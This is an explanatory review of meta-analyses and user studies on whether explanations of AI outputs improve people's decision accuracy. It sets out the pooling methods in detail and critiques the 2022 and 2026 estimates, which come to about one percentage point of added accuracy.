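# Do explanations of AI outputs help people? Evidence from meta-analyses and systematic reviews of user studies

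## How explanation studies are run and how their results are pooled

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that give people reasons for an AI system's output or show them how the system works. It developed around machine-learning models that are accurate but opaque. For example, a model may sort loan applications or X-ray images well even though nobody, including its developers, can explain in ordinary terms why it classified a given one as it did. The case for explaining such models is partly legal or moral, since people may have a right to reasons, and partly practical. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) describe the hope that experts will learn from explanations when to trust an AI's recommendation and when to question it.

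Since about 2018, researchers have run many experiments to test whether explanations of AI outputs help people make better decisions, and the results conflict. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) cites some experiments in which explanations helped and others in which they made no difference or did harm. A single experiment with one or two hundred participants rarely settles the question, so several teams have combined the results of many experiments statistically.

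### A typical experiment

Participants are often crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, though some experiments recruit students or doctors. Participants judge a series of cases for which the researchers already know the correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, or whether a meal contains more than a certain share of fat.

In the unaided condition, participants do the task without AI. With AI-only support, they see the AI's answer, such as that a review is fake, before giving their own. With explained support, they also see an explanation of the AI's answer, perhaps with the review's most important words highlighted in colour. Participants make the final decision in all three conditions.

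Researchers usually assign each participant to one condition at random. Some instead put each participant through several conditions in turn, which requires fewer people but lets one condition affect the next. For example, someone who has read forty explanations of why reviews look fake has learned something about fake reviews and will use that knowledge in a later round without AI help. Cochrane, whose handbook sets the usual standards for pooling medical trials, calls this carry-over and warns that it usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. Both Schemmer and colleagues and Haag exclude such designs.

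The choice of comparison matters a good deal more. The data of Schemmer and colleagues include five tasks for which researchers measured accuracy in all three conditions:

| Task | Unaided (%) | AI-only support (%) | Explained support (%) | Explained minus unaided (points) | Explained minus AI-only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat content of a meal, from a photograph | 46.5 | 68.0 | 74.0 | +27.5 | +6.0 |
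| Breed of a dog, from a photograph | 68.1 | 79.9 | 80.1 | +12.0 | +0.2 |
| A person's income, from census data | 64.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 63.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| Whether an online comment is toxic | 54.4 | 52.5 | 51.8 to 52.6 | −2.6 to −1.8 | −0.7 to +0.1 |

In the meal experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, people with explained support outperformed unaided people by 27.5 percentage points. People who saw only the AI's answer outperformed unaided people by 21.5 points, so the explanation added 6. In the dog experiment, by Fügener and colleagues, the advice accounts for 11.8 of the 12 points. Comparing explained support with the unaided condition therefore mostly measures the benefit of the AI's advice. That is useful to know before buying a system, but it shows very little about explanations, and Haag cautions against interpreting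 it as their effect. Comparing explained support with AI-only support measures the added effect of explanations, because people receive the same advice in both conditions.

### What the participant sees

Most of the experiments use one of three explanation types. Suppose an AI predicts that a used car will fail its annual inspection. A feature attribution shows the owner which inputs mattered. In this case, the high mileage and old brake discs counted towards failure, and the recent service counted against it. An example-based explanation shows similar cases, such as three cars of the same model and mileage that all failed. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would alter the output. For instance, the AI would have predicted a pass if the brake discs had been new.

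Syntheses apply these categories differently. Haag groups "anchors" with counterfactuals, although an anchor does the opposite of a counterfactual by identifying the facts that keep the prediction the same whatever else changes. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score ("87% sure") as an explanation, and they include the dog experiment on that basis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, record confidence scores and explanations separately. The same group of participants can therefore count as having received explanations in one synthesis but not in another.

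### Accuracy, reliance and trust

Accuracy is the share of cases that the participant gets right. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice. Trust is an attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.

An explanation that increases people's trust in an AI, and so their reliance on it, does not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Without an explanation, a participant follows it on 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so scores 80 (70 by agreeing and 10 by overruling). With an explanation that makes the AI more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, the participant follows 75 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. The participant now relies on the AI in ten more cases but still scores 80 (75 plus 5), because the drop in underreliance (rejecting the AI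 when it is right) cancels out the rise in overreliance (following it when it is wrong).

A similar pattern appeared in an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on choosing insulin doses, summarised by Schemmer and colleagues. People given explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people given only its advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Higher trust also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Participants in the meal experiment caught the AI's errors better with example-based explanations, but preferred and trusted the rule-based ones more.

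### From group averages to an effect size

Studies report results on different scales, so pooling starts by turning each result into a number without units. All the main meta-analyses of accuracy use Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ is the mean accuracy with explained support and M₂ the mean with AI-only support. S is the pooled standard deviation, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups:

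S = √{ [(n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

The correction is J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9]. It shaves about 4% off the estimate when there are 20 people in all, and next to nothing when there are 200. The variance of g, which expresses how far chance could have moved the estimate, is approximately

v = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + g² / [2(n₁ + n₂)]

In a hypothetical study with two groups of 100, mean accuracy is 70% with AI-only support and 72% with AI support plus explanations, and the standard deviation is 12 points in both groups. The raw standardised difference is 2/12, or 0.167, and multiplying it by J, which is 0.996, gives a g of 0.166. The variance is 200/10,000 plus a small term, or 0.0201, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.142. The 95% confidence interval is g plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.11 to 0.44. In percentage points, the result is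 compatible with anything from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.3.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make the same benefit look larger or smaller depending on the length of the test. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, point out that standardising makes sense only if standard deviations differ between studies because the scales differ, and not because some measurements are noisier. In explanation studies, some surely are noisier. If a person's true accuracy is 70%, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of about 12 points on a test of 15 cases, but only about 2 points on a test of 500. If people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 6 points and an explanation adds 2 points for everybody, g is about 0.15 on the short test and 0.32 on the long one. Vaccaro and colleagues found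 tests with as few as 15 distinct items and as many as 500 among their experiments, and they acknowledge that their weights ignore this difference.

### Pooling three studies by hand

Study A is the invented study. The example also includes a small study with a striking result and a large one with a slight effect in the opposite direction. All three have a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Study | People per group | AI-only support (%) | Explained support (%) | g | Variance | 95% interval |
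|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 0.17 | 0.0201 | −0.11 to 0.44 |
| B | 50 | 69.0 | 75.0 | 0.50 | 0.0412 | 0.10 to 0.89 |
| C | 200 | 70.2 | 69.0 | −0.10 | 0.0100 | −0.30 to 0.10 |

A meta-analysis is at bottom a weighted average. With inverse-variance weighting each study gets the weight w = 1/v, so that precise studies count for more:

M = Σ(w × g) / Σw

The weights are 49.8 for A, 24.3 for B and 99.9 for C. The weighted average is 0.06, with a standard error of 1/√Σw = 0.076 and an interval from −0.09 to 0.21. Study C has 57% of the total weight and brings the average close to zero.

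This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, and its interval rests on the assumption that all three studies estimate one and the same true effect. For explanation studies that is hard to believe, since the tasks, the AI systems and the explanations all differ. The random-effects model drops it:

gᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is the difference between study i's true effect and that average, and εᵢ is sampling error. By convention, the uᵢ follow a normal distribution with variance τ² (tau-squared), which measures how much true effects vary between studies.

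To estimate τ², one first adds up how far the studies lie from the fixed-effect average, in Q = Σw(g − M)². Study A contributes 0.6, B 4.6 and C 2.5, for a total of 7.7. If sampling error were the only thing at work, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one (k − 1), which is 2 here. The simplest estimator, by DerSimonian and Laird, turns the excess into a variance:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / (Σw − Σw² / Σw)

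That gives a τ² of 5.7/99.0, or 0.058, so true effects have a standard deviation τ of about 0.24. The studies' new weights, 1/(v + τ²), are 12.8, 10.1 and 14.7. The average rises from 0.06 to 0.15, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.47.

Both calculations used the same data. The average moved because adding the same τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal, which raised the small study B's share of the total weight from 14% to 27%. Deeks and colleagues regard this as an awkward feature of the model, since a random-effects analysis amplifies the bias when small studies report larger effects because journals pass over those with disappointing results.

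Heterogeneity, or I², is the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not account for:

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q

I² is 74% in the example. The handbook gives overlapping bands as a rough guide, in which 30% to 60% may be moderate heterogeneity and 75% or more is considerable, but it warns that thresholds mislead. One reason is that I² is a proportion, so it depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much their results differ. If A, B and C each had ten times as many participants and the same means, I² would rise to about 97%, although the three results would be as far apart as before.

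The prediction interval is a more direct way to show the disagreement. It is the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom (many older programs use k − 2, which makes the interval wider). People often mistake the confidence interval for this range, an error that Deeks and colleagues specifically point out. A confidence interval shows only the uncertainty about the average. With enough studies, it becomes very narrow even if explanations help greatly in one setting and harm in another, while the prediction interval stays wide.

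For A, B and C, t is 4.30 and the prediction interval runs from −1.10 to 1.40, which is too wide to tell us much. Three studies are too few to estimate τ² well, and the handbook encourages prediction intervals only when there are about five or more. The confidence interval above is also unreliable, since it treats the τ² estimated from these three studies as if it were known exactly. The Knapp-Hartung adjustment, used both by Haag and by Vaccaro and colleagues, accounts for the uncertainty and widens the confidence interval to between −0.57 and 0.87. Deeks and colleagues advise reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted intervals when there are only two or three studies, because they expect the unadjusted one to be too narrow and the adjusted one may be too wide.

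### Several explanations, one control group

The discussion so far treats each comparison as separate evidence, but comparisons within an explanation study are often not independent. In an experiment on toxic comments, Carton and colleagues compared three ways of highlighting text, each tested on 80 people, with a single control group of about 80 who had AI support alone. If that group had unusually careless readers by chance, all three highlighting styles would look better than they are. With groups of equal size, the sampling errors of any two such comparisons have a correlation of 0.5.

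Ignoring the overlap in effect counts the control group three times. Each comparison has a variance of about 1/80 + 1/80, so it gets a weight of about 40, and the three comparisons together give the experiment a weight of about 120. If the highlighting groups were merged into a single group of 240 and compared once with the 80 controls, the weight would be only about 60.

One remedy is to divide the control group. Schemmer and colleagues enter Carton's controls as three groups of 27, each with the original mean and standard deviation, and Haag does something similar. Each comparison then has a weight of about 20, which returns the total to the correct 60. Cochrane calls this a partial fix because the three results are still correlated. It recommends merging the explanation groups in most situations, but reviewers then can't compare explanation types.

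In a random-effects analysis, using divided comparisons also gives an experiment more weight simply for testing more variants. With τ² at 0.058, the divided comparisons have a joint weight of about 28, against 13 for the merged one. Cochrane expects such differences to be trivial in practice, but that is less reassuring in this literature, where one experiment often tests three or four explanations.

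The other remedy is a three-level model, which adds a term for the experiment that a comparison belongs to:

gᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + wᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

All comparisons in experiment j share uⱼ, while wᵢⱼ (unrelated to the weights above) is specific to comparison i. The model therefore estimates variation between experiments separately from variation within them, and it no longer treats ten comparisons from one experiment as ten experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues needed a model like this for their 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The extra level does not by itself account for shared control groups, whose chance variation enters the error term εᵢⱼ. To handle this, the team added robust variance estimation, which calculates standard errors from the scatter of whole experiments and so does not require comparisons within an experiment to be independent.

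### Pooling, counting and mapping

A meta-analysis needs a mean, a standard deviation and a group size from every study, and many papers omit one of them. Haag had to drop eight studies that lacked a standard deviation, after writing to their authors without success. Where such gaps are common, reviewers often count how many studies found a benefit and how many did not.

Counts of this kind are easy to read but often wrong. By statistical significance, one of the three invented studies (B) counts as a success. If study A had recruited 400 people per group and found the same 70% and 72%, its interval would run from 0.03 to 0.31 and the count would rise to two out of three, even though the explanation helped people no more than before. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, call counting by significance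 unacceptable for this reason. They also cite a surprising result by Hedges and Vevea that the chance of such a count detecting a real effect shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

McKenzie and Brennan accept counting studies by the direction of their effects alone when papers report too little for a better method. By that rule, studies A and B favour explanations and study C does not. The count doesn't show how large the effects are, and it gives study C, with 400 participants, the same weight as study B, with 100.

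Other reviews map the studies without combining their results. They record which tasks researchers chose, whom they recruited, which types of explanation they tested, what they measured, and whether participants made the real decision or a substitute for it, such as guessing what the AI would say. Such a map cannot show whether explanations help, but readers can use it to see whose decisions an average describes. A hospital would want to know, for example, if most of those decisions came from crowdworkers sorting hotel reviews.

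## The first meta-analysis of accuracy, from 2022

Schemmer and colleagues published the first pooled estimate of how much explanations add to the accuracy of people's decisions. Their search ended in February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, so none of the explanations in their data came from a chatbot.

### From 393 records to nine papers

Schemmer and colleagues ran a keyword search of Scopus, a large database of research abstracts, which returned 393 records. They looked for papers with at least one user study that measured how well people did the same task alone and with AI support. They also followed citations to and from the papers that qualified, and ended up with 33 papers.

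Four further requirements reduced the 33 papers to nine. The task had to be classification, meaning a choice between fixed answers, which ruled out experiments where people estimate a price or a probability. Researchers had to have measured mean accuracy, so that results could be compared across studies. Each participant had to work in only one condition. The group sizes and standard deviations had to be available from the paper, its graphs or its authors. Schemmer and colleagues don't report how many papers failed each requirement, but they attribute the small size of their comparison between AI support with and without explanations to missing standard deviations.

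These rules select papers by design and reporting, not by result, and experiments on both sides of the question are missing from the nine selected papers. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues describe two of these experiments in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Lai and Tan found that explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews, while Green and Chen found no added benefit when people estimated the risks of loans and of reoffending.

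### The added effect of explanations

Only six of the nine papers had a group that received AI support without explanations. These six provided 11 comparisons with 999 participants. The pooled Hedges' g was 0.07 in favour of explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30 (p = 0.53). I² was 57%, and the prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74.

| Task | What the AI's advice came with | People (explained / AI-only) | g (95% interval) | Weight (%) |
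|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Rules | 50 / 50 | −0.55 (−0.95 to −0.15) | 11.8 |
| Income, small experiment | Feature attribution | 9 / 9 | −0.49 (−1.43 to 0.45) | 4.5 |
| Toxic comments | Highlighted keywords | 80 / 27 | −0.09 (−0.52 to 0.35) | 11.0 |
| Income, small experiment | Confidence score | 9 / 9 | −0.03 (−0.96 to 0.89) | 4.6 |
| Toxic comments | Full highlighting | 80 / 27 | −0.02 (−0.45 to 0.42) | 11.0 |
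| Toxic comments | Partial highlighting | 80 / 27 | 0.01 (−0.42 to 0.45) | 11.0 |
| Dog breeds | Confidence score | 152 / 160 | 0.02 (−0.20 to 0.24) | 15.7 |
| Income, larger experiment | Rules | 50 / 50 | 0.28 (−0.11 to 0.68) | 11.9 |
| Fat content of meals | Examples and rules | 65 / 19 | 0.50 (−0.01 to 1.02) | 9.5 |
| Insulin dose | Rules | 15 / 8 | 0.59 (−0.29 to 1.46) | 4.9 |
| Insulin dose | Examples | 15 / 8 | 1.36 (0.40 to 2.32) | 4.3 |

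A third of the weight in the meta-analysis comes from one experiment on toxic comments. Only the intervals for reoffending and for insulin doses with examples, two of the eleven, exclude zero. But the researchers who ran those experiments found no significant difference in accuracy in either one.

### The most negative result

Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 crowdworkers and paid them $4 each. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half whether people earned more than a certain amount. Within each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations were anchors, which are written as rules. After 10 practice cases, everyone judged 50 cases and was told after each one whether they had been right.

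On the income task, the AI was correct about 84% of the time, and people who also saw the rules scored 3 points higher than those who saw only its advice. On the reoffending task, the AI was correct about 69% of the time, and people who also saw the rules scored 3.9 points lower according to the meta-analysis, which gives the g of −0.55. Ten of the 50 people who saw only the advice outscored the AI on that task, compared with three of the 50 who also saw the rules.

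However, Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant differences between the three reoffending groups, with every p-value above 0.75. Their test corrects for multiple comparisons, which raises p-values, but a gap of 3.9 points should still have produced a much lower one. The real gap was probably smaller. Alufaisan and colleagues show the averages with and without the rules only in a graph, which Schemmer and colleagues may have misread. They acknowledge that they had to take many standard deviations from graphs, with two people reading each value separately.

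### The most positive result

In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 healthy people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes. For each meal, participants saw three facts, such as the temperature, their hours of sleep and the alcohol they planned to drink, and chose whether to take more or less insulin than usual. They practised on 18 cases, learning the right answer each time, and then judged 30 more. The AI was right in two-thirds of the cases.

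The researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of generating them with an XAI method. One group of 15 saw rules, such as the temperature at which the advice would have changed. Another 15 saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where the alternative had been correct. The remaining 15 saw only the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues give average scores of 65% with AI-only support, 70% with rules and 73% with examples. With the standard deviations they report, between 5 and 9 points, the 8-point gain from examples gives a g of 1.36. But these figures don't match the original analysis by van der Waa and colleagues. They would give an F statistic (variation between groups relative to variation within them) of about 4.9 for the three groups, which is significant, while the original analysis reported 1.7, with a p-value of 0.19. If the averages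 are right, the standard deviations must have been nearer 12 points, and g for the examples was about 0.65.

This experiment also may not belong in the sample, since it had no unaided group and the stated rules required one. Without it, the pooled estimate falls from 0.07 to −0.01 (−0.21 to 0.18), so the small average benefit depends entirely on one experiment with 45 participants.

The doubts about the two extreme results also affect the estimate of heterogeneity. Those two results contribute about two-thirds of Q, the total from which I² is calculated. The other nine comparisons differ no more than expected from sampling error, and their average stays close to 0.07 (about −0.07 to 0.22). Removing the most extreme results always makes a set look more uniform, but these two are also doubtful for a separate reason, found in the original papers. The prediction interval therefore probably exaggerates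 how much the effect varied across these tasks, though real differences could easily go undetected in nine mostly small comparisons.

### Confidence scores counted as explanations

Two of the eleven comparisons, which carried a fifth of the weight, tested only a confidence score. Schemmer and colleagues classed such scores as explanations so that AI-only support would always mean a prediction alone. Both results were close to zero. Without them, the pooled estimate would be about 0.11, with a wider interval from −0.20 to 0.41.

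Counting confidence scores as explanations had a larger effect on which data the comparison excluded. Bansal and colleagues had tested explanations against advice with a confidence score, so the reclassification removed their baseline and excluded about 1,400 participants. The groups with explanations had scored within 1.5 points of those with only a confidence score. Haag instead treated advice with a confidence score as AI-only support.

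### Explained support against no support

Schemmer and colleagues found a much larger difference between people given AI advice with explanations and people without AI help. Across 33 comparisons with 5,083 participants, g was 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.79. I² was 85% and the prediction interval ran from −0.54 to 1.71, so a new study could still find that people do worse with explained AI advice than on their own.

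The averages of 0.59 and 0.07 come largely from different experiments, so subtracting one from the other does not reliably give the effect of the AI's advice. Three papers with no AI-only group, by Bansal, Liu and Lai and their colleagues, supplied 26 of the 33 comparisons.

In the same data, AI support with explanations helped more on text tasks than on tabular ones (p < 0.0001 for the subgroup difference). On text, people with this support outperformed unaided people by 0.72 (0.50 to 0.93) across 23 comparisons. On tabular data, the difference was 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26) across eight comparisons. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that text may be more intuitive for people.

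That explanation may be right, but the eight tabular results come from only two papers, and seven of them concern criminal defendants. The eighth, from the income task of Alufaisan and colleagues, has a g of 0.78, which is above the average for text. The AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than unaided people on that task, but only about 5 points more accurate on reoffending. The tabular average may therefore be low because the AI could do little to improve people's accuracy at predicting reoffending. Text did not guarantee a benefit either, since all three comparisons on toxic comments were negative.

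The best evidence for a real difference comes from Liu and colleagues, who used similar explanations on both kinds of data. When people guessed someone's profession from a biography, their accuracy rose from 63.5% unaided to about 73% with AI support and explanations. On two tasks about defendants, accuracy stayed around 60%. But the tasks also differed in subject and difficulty. The subgroup analysis compares AI support plus explanations with no support at all, so it can't show whether the explanations themselves work better on text.

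### Do explanations do nothing?

Schemmer and colleagues write in their abstract that they "find no effect of explanations" beyond the AI's predictions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues as evidence that explanations based on rules or features typically don't improve performance.

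This is a fair summary of the significance tests. Among the papers that compared explained with AI-only support, Schemmer and colleagues name only the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as finding a significant gain in accuracy. But most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain. With 50 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant. The standard deviations in these data are mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points. At 10 points, an explanation would have to raise accuracy by about 4 points, so the result would usually not be significant for an explanation that reliably added 2.

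Pooling the studies reduces the uncertainty, but not enough to show whether explanations raise or lower accuracy. At the same standard deviation, the confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.30 runs from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 3. Over 10,000 decisions, that is between 150 more mistakes and 300 fewer, a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank. Haag's larger estimate of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) is statistically significant and the 2022 estimate is not, but Haag's lies well within the 2022 interval.

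Showing that the average effect is negligible would take far more data. If the true average were zero and true effects varied as much as Schemmer and colleagues estimated (a τ² of 0.07), getting a confidence interval no wider than −0.1 to 0.1 would require about 30 independent comparisons, even if each had unlimited participants.

The experiment by Marusich and colleagues has a similar limitation, although it is larger than most. They gave 320 people advice from GPT-4o, a large language model, on predicting incomes or whether students would pass a course. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). The comparison between the 240 people who read explanations and the 80 who did not has a margin of error of roughly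 0.25 standard deviations either way, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

The possible benefit also depends on the task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reasoner who knows the facts of a case, the AI's prediction and how both relate to the right answer. They prove that an explanation computed from those facts and that prediction cannot improve the reasoner's decisions, because it contains no new information. Explanations can therefore help only people who fail to make full use of what is already in front of them. The most that an explanation could be worth on a given task is

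Δ = R_X − R_∅

R_X is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who knows the facts of each case, and R_∅ is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who knows only how common each answer is.

In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, each answer was correct half the time, so R_∅ is 50%. R_X is at least as high as the AI's accuracy, since the AI works from the same facts. That makes Δ at least 19 points for reoffending and 34 for income. People with AI support but no explanations had already gained about 14 and 20 of those points. That left room for explanations to add about 5 points on reoffending and 14 on income, or more if the AI missed patterns that an ideal reasoner would find. Still, a failure to improve accuracy on the reoffending task is weak evidence about tasks where people leave more of the available information unused.

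## The 2026 meta-analysis of 27 papers on classification accuracy

Schemmer and colleagues had too little data to tell whether explanations raise or lower accuracy on average. Haag's 2026 meta-analysis pooled 27 papers, three times as many as theirs, and its comparison of AI support with and without explanations included 7,706 participants, up from 999. An earlier workshop paper, Haag (2024), *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, covered 14 papers with much the same methods.

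| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9 | 14 | 27 |
| Explained minus AI-only support (g) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Explained support minus unaided (g) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

The estimated added effect of explanations is almost the same as in 2022, but its interval is now a third as wide and just excludes zero. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples didn't overlap. The 27 papers include all but one of the nine from 2022. The missing one is the dog experiment by Fügener and colleagues, which tested only a confidence score. Where shared papers gave no exact standard deviation, Haag also reused the 2022 figures, so errors in values read from graphs may have carried over.

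### Which experiments qualified

Haag searched Scopus, Web of Science and EBSCOhost and found 786 records after removing duplicates. Only ten of the 27 papers came from this search. Haag found the other 17, including the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by following citations to and from relevant papers. Keyword searches evidently miss much of this literature, so the meta-analysis may lack other experiments that qualify.

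In all, 235 papers tested one of the three main explanation types on people and measured how well they did a task. Haag excluded 208 of them and counted each under a single reason:

| Reason for exclusion | Papers |
|---|---|
| No group with AI-only support or no support | 82 |
| Participants worked in several conditions | 47 |
| No usable measure of right and wrong decisions | 37 |
| Participants saw no explanation during the task itself | 19 |
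| Participants had to predict the AI's output | 15 |
| No standard deviation | 8 |

More than a third of the 235 papers had no suitable control group, so at most they could compare explanations with each other.

Excluding the 47 papers in which people worked in several conditions avoids carry-over from one condition to the next, but it also discards some precise comparisons, because a person who works in both conditions serves as their own control. If people's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, testing 50 people in both gives as precise an estimate as splitting 200 people into two groups. This matters most when participants are scarce, as doctors are, so the exclusion probably biases the sample towards people who are easy to recruit. Haag's summaries mention medical participants in only one of the 33 studies in the 27 papers, a study of neurological diagnosis.

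In the 15 papers that asked people to predict the AI's output, explanations had a built-in advantage because they described what participants had to guess. Someone who learns that an AI rates cars lower for high mileage can predict its rating of the next car without getting better at judging cars. Excluding these papers probably lowers the average effect, and it makes the result easier to apply to real decisions.

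Haag also dropped some conditions within the included papers to make the studies more alike. Two papers had tested both random and genuine explanations, and Haag kept only the results for genuine ones. From one of these papers, on offensive tweets, Haag used only the results for AI systems of high and medium accuracy. These choices are reasonable, but they remove situations in which explanations seem especially likely to mislead. The pooled result therefore covers genuine explanations from reasonably accurate systems. It also provides little evidence about explanations written by large language models, because the newest of the 27 papers date from 2024 and Haag required explanations to be feature attributions, examples or counterfactuals.

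### About one percentage point

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is typical of the 2022 data, the added effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6. That is about 90 fewer mistakes over 10,000 decisions. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain would be less than half a point, and with 12 it would be 1.1. A randomly chosen person given AI support with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person given AI support alone about 52.5% of the time.

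AI support with explanations had a much larger advantage over no support. The average effect (g = 0.52) is about 5 points of accuracy at the same standard deviation, though results varied widely (I² = 86%). When Haag removed the three most extreme estimates, the average fell to 0.40, but I² only fell to 84%. As in the 2022 meta-analysis, the averages for the two comparisons come largely from different experiments, since only six papers contributed to both.

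I² was 50% for the added effect of explanations. Haag gives no prediction interval, but the published figures allow a rough one. The average effect was 0.09 with a t of 2.39, so its standard error is 0.09/2.39, or about 0.038. If the 68 comparisons all had about the same weight, each would have a total variance of 68 × 0.038², or about 0.097. An I² of 50% means that half of this variance is variation in true effects, which gives a τ of about 0.22 and a prediction interval from about −0.35 to 0.53. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a new system's explanations could plausibly lower people's accuracy by 3.5 points or raise it by 5.

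Haag takes a more reassuring view of the variation, concluding that a few unusual conditions cause most of it. Removing five estimates with unusually large residuals left the average at 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) and cut I² to 15%. Haag may be right, but in a set of 68 estimates, about three should have residuals that large by chance even if the model is correct. The five estimates also came from real experiments, and a company can't know beforehand whether its own system will be an exception.

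The interval's lower limit of 0.01 is less certain than it seems, because the 68 comparisons come from only 23 papers and Haag's analysis treats them as separate studies, apart from dividing up shared control groups. For example, three of the papers come from overlapping teams that tested explanations on the same kind of task, deciding whether a mushroom is edible, and all three found gains. A three-level model would have allowed for similarities within experiments and would probably have given a wider interval. A standard error only 20% larger would make the interval include zero.

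### A different baseline

The 2022 and 2026 estimates also measure slightly different things, because Haag counts advice with a confidence score as AI-only support. The 2026 estimate therefore includes the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which the 2022 comparison left out. It also includes one of the mushroom experiments, at a public art festival, where visitors with AI-only support saw a confidence rating and others also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the AI.

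The better baseline depends on the decision. A hospital whose software already displays confidence scores needs to know what an explanation adds to them. If the software displays only a diagnosis, adding a confidence score might help as much as adding an explanation, and is usually easier. Haag's average mixes both baselines, so it doesn't quite measure the effect of explanations against either one. Haag lists this as a limitation but does not estimate the two effects separately.

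### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag rated every study with RoB 2, a tool for judging how much flaws in a randomised trial could have distorted a result. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *RoB 2*, partly so that reviewers could compare results at different levels of risk. The reviewer answers factual questions in five areas, such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* that the overall rating is at least as bad as the worst rating in any area.

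| Area | An example of what could go wrong | What Haag found |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | More able people end up in one group | The main source of concern: papers often omit how they formed groups or whether the groups were alike |
| Departures from the planned treatment | Researchers drop eligible people after assigning them | Concerns in some studies, also because participants might have talked to each other |
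| Missing results | Struggling participants quit one group more often | No general concern |
| Measurement | A marker who knows the groups favours one | No general concern |
| Choice of reported result | Researchers run several analyses and report the best | Concerns where a study had no advance plan or excluded over 10% of participants |

Dropping participants can easily distort the results of a study on explanations. For example, long explanations might make careless participants fail attention checks more often. If researchers remove everyone who fails, the remaining participants who saw explanations would be more careful than those in the control group, and would score higher even if the explanations were useless.

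Haag rated 17 studies low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four high risk. The added effect of explanations rose with the rating, although the 2024 version had shown no such steady rise:

| Risk of bias | Added effect, 2026 (g) | Added effect, 2024 (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.07 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) | −0.02 |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 0.38 |

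The differences between the three groups are significant in both versions (p = 0.02 in 2026), but most of the pattern comes from the high-risk studies. The 2026 intervals imply a difference of 0.06, plus or minus about 0.17, between the low-risk studies and those with some concerns. The high-risk estimate is based on nine comparisons from four studies, which may differ from the others in their tasks as well as their quality. In the comparison with unaided people, low-risk studies found the larger effect (0.62 compared with 0.37), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

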